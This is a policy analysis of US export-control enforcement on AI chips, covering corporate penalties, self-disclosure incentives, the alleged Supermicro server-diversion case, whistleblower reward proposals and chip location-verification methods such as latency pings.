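Bosch, the German engineering company, got exactly the discount in the guidelines. From September 2020 to September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold to Huawei without the licences they needed. The goods came from abroad, but the EAR covered them because Bosch and its suppliers had made or tested them with equipment derived from American technology. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces the problem to an email in which a compliance employee confused this rule with another about the share of American parts in a product. Bosch had more than 400,000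 employees, but its US export-control team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on it part-time.

Other companies repeatedly warned Bosch about selling to Huawei. In September 2020 a firm that assembled and tested Bosch's sensors said that selling them to Huawei might be illegal. In June 2023 a prospective supplier cited the rule and a $300 million penalty that BIS had imposed on Seagate, a maker of disk drives, for sales to Huawei. The managing director of Bosch's sensor subsidiary responded that this made the prospective supplier unsuitable. The supplier was right about the law but lost a potential customer, which gives other companies a reason not to speak up.

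When Bosch finally discovered the violations, it disclosed them before finishing its own investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure, Bosch's cooperation, BIS's penalty and the 66 people Bosch had added to its compliance staff. Bosch also agreed to give up its $11.4 million pre-tax profit from the sales, but the two agencies credited its payments against each other, so the total stayed at $36.2 million, about three times that profit. Without disclosure, the guidelines would have allowed a penalty of up to $72.4 million in an ordinary case and about twice that in an egregious one, and Bosch would also have risked prosecution.

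Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines, had much more to lose by obeying the rules. In spring 2020 it began planning to move some work on its ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, from Massachusetts to South Korea in case the US government restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. On 25 September BIS sent it a letter requiring licences for sales to SMIC. The next day a manager wrote that the company had to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

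Applied Materials sought export licences but did not wait for them. It sent partly built machines and the parts to finish them to South Korea, completed and tested them there, and shipped them to SMIC. Its compliance staff believed that the Korean work made the machines foreign products outside the EAR. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes this as a misunderstanding, because the staff had used a test from customs law that is not in the EAR. BIS still imposed the maximum fine, ordered two audits, and issued a suspended three-year export ban, which it can activate if the company doesn't pay or complete the audits. The compliance employees and senior executives responsible have left the company, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

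The company's misunderstanding may have been sincere, but it also served the company's interests. With $25.8 billion in annual revenue, the company could have asked BIS whether its theory was correct before shipping 54 machines. *$253M Settlement Raises the Bar on Re-Exports* (McBride and Dibble, 2026) observes that internal emails and checklists became the government's evidence of conscious risk-taking. Some companies may therefore decide to put less in writing, which is the kind of response Arlen and Kraakman's theory predicts.

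Comparing Bosch's 50% with Applied Materials' 200% does not show how much disclosure reduces a penalty, because the cases differ in other ways. Applied Materials reorganised production for a single restricted customer after BIS had written to it about that customer, whereas Bosch mostly failed to understand a complicated rule. Penalties also vary widely among the disclosed cases. GlobalFoundries paid 3% of the value of its shipments, while Exyte, a German firm that designs and builds chip factories, paid 54%, although its goods were low-technology items such as flowmeters and some reached SMIC through local distributors.

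Exyte still paid much less than the maximum of more than $5 million (Mondaq, 2026). But its lawyers could hardly have predicted the result from the GlobalFoundries case. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS gets tougher on companies that disclose violations, more of them may handle violations internally. BIS could reduce this risk by promising a fixed discount for prompt and complete disclosures, at least when managers did not know about the violation. The guidelines set base penalties only as "up to" certain amounts, which gives BIS flexibility but makes it hard for companies to plan.

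These cases are also an imperfect guide to AI chips. The risk-intelligence firm Kharon found that almost all the 2026 cases it reviewed involved SMIC, a well-known company on the Entity List. If a server maker sells to an unknown Malaysian start-up, BIS is much less likely to trace the goods to a forbidden user, so the server maker has less reason to disclose.

### Evidence from environmental law

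Environmental regulators have tested self-disclosure on a larger scale. Under a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1995, a company that discovers a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. If it finds the violation less systematically, it can still get 75% off that part. The agency may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. In the simple model, these discounts make disclosure worthwhile at a much lower risk of detection than BIS's 50% discount does.

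Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) matched facilities that had reported their own violations with similar facilities that had not, and compared how each group changed. The self-reporting facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance even though regulators inspected them less afterwards, so the regulators seem to have been right to trust them.

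The two researchers' other work suggests that this trust depends on enforcement. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if reporting brought immunity from prosecution. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, and found that those that promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

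This is better evidence than a handful of settlements, although companies choose whether to report, and matching cannot completely rule out that those that reported were already improving. The comparison with chips is also limited, because an EPA inspector can return to a factory a year later to check whether it still pollutes the air, while a server may be in another country by then. BIS would be wise to copy the larger discounts, but they will lead to few disclosures from sellers that are never inspected.

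### Trusted status and faster licences

A government can also reward companies before anything goes wrong. BIS's validated end-user programme lets approved buyers receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS opened it to data centres in 2024. An applicant has to give the US government information about its customers and security, and must accept visits to check that it is keeping its promises. In return, an approved company gets chips sooner and can plan construction with more confidence.

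The risk of losing trusted status gives a company another reason to comply. Suppose a cloud provider expects the status to be worth $250 million over several years, and a questionable customer would bring it $70 million in profit. If the provider sees a 10% chance of a $200 million fine, the expected fine is $20 million, which would not deter it. But BIS can withdraw trusted status on weaker evidence than it needs for a fine, so the provider might see a 25% chance of losing the status, which adds an expected loss of $62.5 million. The total expected cost of $82.5 million exceeds the profit, so the provider refuses the customer.

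For this to work, companies must believe that good behaviour will protect their status. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw validated end-user status from foreign-owned chip factories in China. In the announcement, BIS did not accuse the factories of diverting anything, but it called the programme a "loophole" and complained that American-owned factories did not have the same privilege. It gave the companies 120 days to get licences, and said it would let them run their existing plants but not expand or upgrade them. BIS may have had good reasons, but a data centre operator could conclude that years of careful compliance will not protect it from a change of policy.

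Diplomacy can also influence who gets the privilege. In July 2026 BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence. BIS cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States and its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. A company in Malaysia with equally good security might wonder whether improving it further would get the same treatment.

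BIS could make the bargain clearer by publishing the grounds on which a company would lose its status. A false statement about a customer, a refusal to admit inspectors or an unreported removal of chips should be enough. A company that honestly reports missing chips should keep its status unless it was careless, because companies would otherwise be safer keeping quiet. If BIS ends the privilege for policy reasons, it could give companies with clean records a longer transition.

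Governments could reward safer products in the same way. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed that the US government promise chipmakers easier access to some export markets if they build in certain security features. Such a licence exception would let Nvidia recover its engineering costs through extra sales. BIS would have to test the features first, since a chipmaker would have good reason to exaggerate how well they worked.

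Faster licensing would be a simpler reward. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS became slower, on average, at processing applications during 2025 and early 2026. If capital costs a seller 8% a year, a three-month delay to a $100 million order costs it about $2 million, and the buyer may switch to another supplier in the meantime. Applied Materials turned to its Korean plan partly because it feared that SMIC would switch to foreign competitors while BIS considered its applications. A quicker refusal would at least have ended the uncertainty. BIS could process applications from companies that have passed an audit first, without lowering its approval standards, though it would need enough staff to keep honest newcomers from waiting indefinitely.

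### Persuasion first, then punishment

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, explains how a regulator can combine rewards and threats. The book describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator should handle most cases at the base, where it tries to persuade companies to obey. If a company takes advantage of its trust, the regulator moves up to warnings, civil penalties and criminal charges, and finally takes away the company's right to do business. If the company reforms, the regulator moves back down.

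The argument for starting with persuasion and escalating when it fails is that companies break rules for different reasons. A regulator that punishes every mistake antagonises firms that meant to obey, and they stop sharing information. But persuasion alone will not stop firms that see an advantage in cheating. Escalation lets the regulator treat each kind of company appropriately without knowing in advance which kind it is. Persuasion also works better when severe penalties are possible, because a company knows what may follow if it ignores a request.

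BIS has the powers to build such a pyramid. It can offer advice, send a warning letter, require training and audits, impose a fine, revoke licences or ban a company from exporting, and it can refer a case for prosecution. For a server maker whose customer turns out to be a front company, the steps might look like this:

1. The server maker reports the customer promptly and stops supplying it. BIS asks how the checks failed and helps improve them.
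2. A similar customer gets through because the server maker did not make the improvements. BIS sends a warning letter and requires an outside audit.
3. The auditor finds that sales staff overruled the compliance team. BIS imposes a fine and withdraws any trusted status.
4. The server maker hides another diversion. BIS restricts its exports and asks the Justice Department to prosecute those responsible.

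Enforcement would start at the last step for a company that knowingly helped smugglers, because there is little point in trying to persuade somebody who set up a shell company to deceive BIS.

The approach depends on BIS dealing with the same companies repeatedly, which is realistic for Nvidia, Supermicro and the largest distributors, but not for a reseller that closes after one profitable sale. BIS also has to notice when a company abuses its trust, and BIS's superiors have to let it escalate when the company has powerful friends. Otherwise companies will learn that BIS does nothing after a warning letter.

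BIS currently seems to be neglecting guidance, the base of its enforcement pyramid. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Troutman Pepper Locke adds that the bureau has lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff. The Bosch case suggests that neglecting guidance is shortsighted. Clear advice in 2020 might have prevented four years of violations. The penalty came long after Huawei had received the goods.

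### Do large companies treat fines as a cost?

A $200 million penalty would equal about eight hours of Nvidia's revenue last year. Applied Materials' penalty was about 1% of its annual revenue at the time of the violations. Critics of export enforcement can reasonably ask whether such fines deter companies of this size.

Comparing the penalty with total revenue is somewhat misleading, because a company deciding whether to make a sale should compare the penalty with what it gains from that sale. A $200 million fine on a sale that earns $70 million is a bad deal for a company of any size if BIS is likely to impose it. Low odds of detection are a bigger problem than the size of the fine. Higher fines would help somewhat, and CSIS reports that pending legislation could raise them. If the maximum were four times the value of a sale instead of twice, the break-even probability in the first example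 would fall from 35% to 17.5%.

The objection is stronger when one illegal sale protects a much larger business. Applied Materials estimated that its ion implanter sales to SMIC brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, but that losing all of SMIC's business would have an economic impact of more than $1 billion a year. The penalty was twice the value of the illegal shipments but only about a quarter of that yearly loss. A company that weighed only the fine against the lost business might have shipped the machines even if it was certain to be fined.

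A ban on exports changes this calculation because a company cannot avoid it by paying. Applied Materials earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, and a legal commentary on Mondaq describes an export ban for such a company as "effectively the death penalty". The suspended ban is therefore a serious threat, but perhaps too severe to be believable. Banning all of Nvidia's exports would stop deliveries to American allies and thousands of honest customers, and Nvidia's managers know that BIS would hesitate to impose such a ban.

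Smaller bans are more credible, and the BIS guidelines allow the bureau to limit a ban to particular goods, destinations or customers. For example, it could stop a server maker from supplying one careless distributor, or from exporting its most advanced servers to one region until it passed an audit. The company would lose money as well as future sales, which its competitors would be happy to take. Prosecutors can also charge the managers who approved an illegal sale, and a prison sentence, unlike a fine, can't be treated as a business expense.

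## Rewards for insiders who report violations

Prosecutors can charge a manager over an illegal sale only if they learn what the manager did, and the manager's colleagues are the people most likely to know. A company may want to obey the export rules while one of its executives helps a smuggler, or its compliance staff may suspect a buyer that its sales staff want to keep. In either case, someone inside the company has the facts that BIS needs, but the company may never report them.

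Employees who know about a violation usually have good reasons to stay quiet. If the company discloses it, shareholders benefit from a lower penalty, while the employee who raised the problem may lose their job. Financial regulators address this by paying insiders for information, and two US senators have proposed that BIS do the same. The prosecutions over Supermicro's servers involve the kind of insider knowledge the senators hope to obtain.

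### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, reportedly OBON in Bangkok, to order servers that were really for buyers in China. After Supermicro delivered the servers, a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on.

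The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said how much of that total was diverted, except for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China.

The indictment suggests that Supermicro's compliance staff suspected something, although an outside commentator told Fortune (2026) that they had apparently missed the scheme. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers.

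Prosecutors say the group also staged thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance team. Some were allegedly in a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. An inspector who compared only the stickers with the sales records might have found nothing wrong.

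Sun, the only defendant who has admitted guilt, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang took part, and no court has yet ruled on how many servers reached China.

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. They allege that Shao used several companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Supermicro replied that it had banned dealings with Megaspeed long before, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026).

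| Defendant | Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Co-founder and former board member | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in 2027 |
| Chang | Former manager in Taiwan | At large |
| Sun | Former contractor and alleged "fixer" | Pleaded guilty; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Shao | Owner of alleged front companies | At large |

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says that the defendants deceived it. In August its independent directors finished an investigation, with help from outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Supermicro says the investigators found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice-president until the charges. The company also dismissed some sales, technical-support and business-development staff for breaking its rules, as 高 (2026) reported in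 *Supermicro宣布完成獨立調查 強化出口合規機制*.

Taiwanese prosecutors have brought a similar case on a smaller scale. In August 2026 they charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia and two senior Supermicro employees, according to The Next Web (2026). They allege that 74 servers with advanced Nvidia chips reached China through Japan and Indonesia, and they seized another 56 before these could leave. They have not accused Nvidia itself. Supermicro says it is cooperating and blames any misconduct on individual employees, whom it has suspended, as Chen (2026) reports in *Supermicro*.

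If the companies' accounts are correct, their promises to cooperate could not have exposed these schemes, because the managers who knew about the schemes were hiding them. But someone on the compliance team may have known which holds had disappeared and who had asked for their removal. Such an employee could already have sent BIS a tip, at some risk and for no reward.

### How the proposed programme would work

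In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would let BIS pay insiders who report export control violations. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025) describes how the act would work and argues for it. The act was still a bill when Grunewald wrote in June 2025.

Suppose an employee of a server maker discovers that a customer's data-centre lease is forged, reports this to BIS and sends the lease. Under the bill, BIS would keep the employee's name confidential and investigate. If it found a violation and imposed a penalty, the employee would receive between 10% and 30% of it. The bill would also protect the employee from retaliation, such as dismissal. People who work for distributors, resellers and foreign data centres could report what they know too.

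Confidentiality is weaker than anonymity, since BIS would know who the employee was even if the employer did not. The bill is modelled on the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, but the SEC also lets insiders report through a lawyer and withhold their names until they claim an award. Anonymity would be valuable in the chip trade, where only three or four people may have seen a particular lease.

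Penalties would go into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for the awards and the staff who review tips, so Congress would not need to give BIS more money. But BIS would have to collect some penalties before it could hire anyone. Grunewald calculates that the median yearly total of export penalties since 1996 is $13 million, adjusted for inflation, and thinks this is enough to start with. Applied Materials' penalty in 2026 was about 19 times as large, so one such case could pay for the programme for years.

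The maximum penalty for a $100 million sale is $200 million, which would bring the employee who reported it an award of $20 million to $60 million. Even if a tip had only a 5% chance of leading to that penalty, the expected award would be at least $1 million. For a $1 million sale at the same odds, the expected award could be as low as $10,000, and few people would risk a career for that. The programme would therefore mainly attract reports of large diversions, which BIS most needs to hear about.

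A large award is less of an incentive if it takes too long to arrive. Grunewald warns that slow reviews have weakened other programmes, since an insider is unlikely to risk a job for a payment that may come ten years later.

### What existing programmes cover

Two federal departments already pay for some related information. The Treasury's programme, which FinCEN runs, covers money laundering and, since December 2022, violations of US sanctions. It can pay 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. A bank employee could qualify by reporting that the bank had ignored suspicious payments for servers. An engineer who reports that a server maker shipped chips to China without a licence generally could not, because the EAR rest on a law the programme does not cover. An export penalty can increase the award only if a sanctions or money-laundering case also succeeds.

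In August 2024 the Justice Department started a three-year pilot programme that pays insiders a share of the money a company forfeits in a criminal case, if the total is more than $1 million. In May 2025 the department extended the programme to sanctions offences and to trade and customs fraud, but it did not list export-control violations by name. Some chip smugglers also commit crimes that are on the list, but an insider who reports them can't be sure of a reward, because prosecutors decide which charges to bring long after the insider has come forward.

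The Manhattan prosecutors who brought the Supermicro case also run a pilot programme for insiders who took part in certain corporate crimes. It offers them an agreement not to prosecute if they come forward early. A warehouse worker who had helped stage dummy servers might value such an agreement more than money.

### Do paid tips work?

The SEC had paid insiders more than $2.2 billion for tips by mid-2025. Since each award is between 10% and 30% of the penalty, Grunewald infers that the tips contributed to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. The brokerage Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 for using customers' money for its own trading, and in 2018 the SEC gave three insiders a combined $83 million, 20% of that sum.

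These totals don't show how many of the cases the SEC would have found anyway, or how many of the insiders would have come forward without an award. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, addresses the second question by examining who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC programme existed. In health care, insiders could often earn a reward, because the government pays many of the bills and the law lets people sue over fraud against the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries.

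Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large. The study also shows why employees might want to be paid for reporting. In 82% of cases where the employee's name became public, the employee said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

Neither body of evidence is about smuggling. Accountants can find most of the evidence of fraud in a company's own books, whereas BIS may have to find servers in another country. Grunewald also cites research suggesting that the SEC programme has reduced misconduct and led companies to strengthen compliance, though he notes that its effect on violations is understudied. If rewards do deter misconduct, that deterrence could help export controls more than the tips would. A manager who needs colleagues to help fake an audit has to worry that any of them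 could report it for a large reward.

### Private suits on the government's behalf

Under the bill, BIS would decide whether to act on a tip. The False Claims Act of 1863 gives insiders more power by letting them sue in the government's name over fraud against it, in what is known as a *qui tam* suit. The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the department declines, the insider can usually continue alone. Successful insiders generally receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In 2022, such suits produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under the act, according to Grunewald.

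The False Claims Act covers false claims for government money and attempts to avoid paying what the government is owed. An illegal chip sale usually involves neither, so Congress would have to authorise insiders to sue over export violations. The main advantage would be that officials could not stop a case by ignoring it. Official inaction is a real concern, since some of the Commerce Department's own investigators have reportedly taken cases to the FBI.

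But private suits would also create problems that BIS can avoid when it controls a case. An insider could sue over a rule that BIS had left unclear, such as the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A trial could require evidence from intelligence agencies or disrupt negotiations with another government. The suits may also be unconstitutional. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that they are, and the government urged an appeals court to overturn that decision. Paying for tips is the safer way to begin, and Congress could add private suits if BIS neglected good tips.

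### Objections to paying for tips

Companies worry that employees who can earn millions from BIS will not tell their own compliance department about a problem. The company then cannot stop the next shipment, and it may lose the chance to disclose the violation itself. The SEC reduces this risk by rewarding insiders who report internally first, even if the company then discloses the violation. The SEC has found in several annual reports that around four in five of the employees it rewarded had first raised their concerns internally. This figure covers only insiders who received awards, but it suggests that many turn to the government when their employer fails to act.

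The SEC generally denies awards to compliance officers and internal auditors unless they report a problem internally and then wait 120 days. The rule is meant to stop them from selling information that their employer pays them to find, but the wait would be too long for the chip trade. At Supermicro, the compliance staff placed the holds, and prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a matter of weeks. BIS could shorten the wait to a few days when a shipment is about to leave, or drop it when a senior manager has overruled the compliance team.

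Large rewards may also attract weak tips. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and it made awards to 47 individuals. BIS has far fewer staff and could not investigate that many tips. The SEC requires insiders to swear that their information is true, and it can ban people who repeatedly send frivolous reports. BIS could also prioritize tips that include a document or a serial number. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that rewards in health care had led to more frivolous suits, although filing a lawsuit takes much more effort than filling in a tip form.

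Some critics fear that people will stage violations to collect the reward. Grunewald points out that this would normally lose money, since conspirators who paid a $10 million penalty would get back at most $3 million. An employee could profit by tricking an employer into a violation, but Grunewald knows of no case of this happening under a similar programme.

The most serious objection is that the programme would offer little to witnesses abroad. Many smugglers buy from small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may be unable to collect a penalty from a reseller with no American assets, in which case a witness promised 30% of the penalty would receive nothing. American protection from retaliation may not help these witnesses either. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC programme's protections did not cover a Taiwanese compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary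 of Siemens, the German engineering company.

Grunewald replies that many of the companies involved are large and have a substantial American presence. He estimates that the award could have exceeded $150 million if an insider had reported TSMC's production for Huawei when it was half finished. A foreign witness can also report on an American supplier. For example, an employee of the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case could have named the Supermicro managers who allegedly directed that company's orders. Because civil penalties generally do not require proof of knowledge, Supermicro might have had to pay even if its other executives were innocent.

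This would not have helped with the $120 million order from 2024. An employee of the Malaysian data centre could have told BIS that the 300 servers were leaving, but the only obvious violators were a shell company and a broker, and neither was likely to pay a fine. BIS could encourage such witnesses to come forward by paying fixed rewards from the same fund whenever a tip leads to a seizure or an addition to the Entity List. A reward of $200,000 would be less than 0.2% of the value of those servers and might be several years' wages for such an employee.

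## Chips that report where they are

The chips in the 300 servers that left the Malaysian data centre in 2024 could have helped to reveal that the servers were gone. Location verification is a technical method for a chip's owner or maker to show roughly where the chip is. It lets a seller keep some of the knowledge it normally loses at delivery and share it with the government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to check on chips after a sale, but provide no way to do so.

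### Measuring distance by delay

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, which it can use to prove its identity without revealing the key. In the ping method, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and records how long the exchange took.

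Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is therefore at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*.

A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delays, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. Landmarks in several cities can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within the calculated distance of each one.

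How fast a chip must reply to show that it is outside China depends on the landmark's distance from China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there should need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. If servers in Johor answer that landmark in five milliseconds, they are within 500 km of it and far from China. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a five-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not rule out southern China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres in Johor.

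Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the method's firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and its landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Even the highest figure is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue last year. Under their plan, chipmakers would write the firmware and set up the landmarks, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or the chips' owners to run a check.

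### What a reply proves and what silence means

A quick, correctly signed reply is good evidence that a particular chip was running within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. It does not show who owns the chip or who is using it. Servers in Johor rented by a Chinese company will pass every location check, so the method does nothing about remote use.

It also cannot locate chips that nobody has plugged in. Avellar and Grunewald note that smugglers could divert chips during shipping or from a warehouse without pings detecting it. Sophisticated opponents may also be able to falsify the measurements, and hacked landmarks can't be trusted. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a specific location and placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. These measures would make cheating harder, but not impossible.

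Ansari argues that hardware for this kind of monitoring should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, which means it is acceptable for an owner to be able to stop the check as long as somebody notices. A missing reply is then a reason to ask questions but not proof of smuggling, because the owner may have switched the server off, changed its network settings or replaced a broken chip. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips at one American supercomputing centre needed replacing each year. At that rate, if Nvidia tracked a million chips abroad, about 4,500 would stop replying each year because they had been replaced. That is roughly three times the number of end-use checks BIS was carrying out each year for all controlled goods. Power cuts and network faults would cause many more short gaps in replies.

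It is easier to tell why chips have stopped responding when many stop at once. The $120 million order contained 2,400 chips, of which about 11 would break in a year at the same rate. If all 2,400 stopped responding in one weekend, the cause would not be faulty chips, and a phone call to the landlord could rule out a power cut. Nvidia would have known within days that the servers were gone, and BIS might then have had time to ask Malaysian customs to look for them.

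The method might have helped in the Supermicro case too. The alleged replica servers would have had no secret keys, so they could not have answered a challenge. An honest buyer may have some servers in storage, but if it claims to be running thousands, most of those should be able to reply.

### Pings and older kinds of checks

Avellar and Grunewald rate verification methods that BIS and companies could introduce within about a year. The table lists five that can help locate chips.

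| Method | What it shows | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents, including signed end-use statements | Where the parties say the chips went | People can forge documents or lie in them | Low |
| Live video tour directed by an inspector | Which machines are on camera | Staff may stage or fake the scene | Medium |
| Site visit with a check of serial numbers | Which machines are in the building that day | Expensive, and soon out of date | High |
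| Random requests to send in particular chips | Whether the owner still has those chips nearby | Needs a register of who owns each chip | High |
| Ping | Roughly where a running chip is | Cannot locate chips in transit or storage | High |

A shell company set up to deceive the seller will sign any declaration the seller asks for. An inventory of serial numbers is more detailed, but it is still the buyer's own declaration. BIS already requires data centres with validated end-user status to keep inventories and report every six months, but if a server leaves just after one report, BIS may not find out until the next.

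Site visits are harder to fake, though the Supermicro case suggests that some smugglers will try. Avellar and Grunewald propose using serial numbers as a first screen, then having a chip that is switched on prove its identity with its key. They would also use pings as a continuous check and send inspectors from BIS or private auditors when something looks wrong. This seems the best way to combine pings and visits, since the pings would help BIS decide which sites to visit.

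Random requests to present chips in person would catch some of the missing chips that pings don't. BIS would name particular serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If a customer has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 chips chosen at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one that is missing. This check works even for chips that have never been plugged in. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake, and honest customers would have to take chips out of working servers, though BIS could lend them replacements.

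These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and a "high" for pings seems generous when nobody has yet used them to enforce export controls on a large scale. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some smugglers can still get round it. That is a sensible standard for enforcement, but it means BIS should not treat a good ping as proof that a customer is honest.

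### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, which used to say that it could not track chips after selling them, introduced a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in late 2025. Data centre operators can use it to see where their chips are and whether they are working properly. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. Converge Digest reports that it also checks cryptographically that the chips are running approved firmware, and that it supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It could therefore cover many chips that Nvidia has already sold, including the H100.

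The operator has to switch the tool on. Nvidia offers it free and originally made it optional. On 30 November 2026, in the week Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must also join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

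*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. When the tool was optional, the operators who chose it were probably among the least likely to be hiding anything. The new requirement should reach riskier customers, but it does not cover universities, ordinary companies that buy their own servers, or front companies posing as either. Nvidia's rule would have applied to the buyers in the $120 million order and the Florida case only if they had called themselves cloud companies.

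The operator sees the data about its own chips. Nvidia runs the service, including the servers that measure the delays, so it should be able to see the results too. The government's access is less clear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, says that BIS uses the records in audits, which suggests that officials see them when they audit a company rather than tracking chips in real time. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government, but that commitment does not specify how soon Nvidia would tell BIS that 2,400 chips had stopped reporting. The EAR impose no general duty on Nvidia to report a customer's missing chips.

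### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require chipmakers to include technology for verifying the location of AI chips before exporting them. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced a bill to do this, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026.

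The March version calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, as far as is practicable, whether somebody has diverted a chip. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds, including pings and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies' own attestations could also count. If Commerce accepted only attestations, the act would mostly add another signed declaration to the ones that smugglers already sign.

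The March text sets three main deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | One year after the act becomes law |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting to BIS | One year after the act becomes law |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Two years after the act becomes law |

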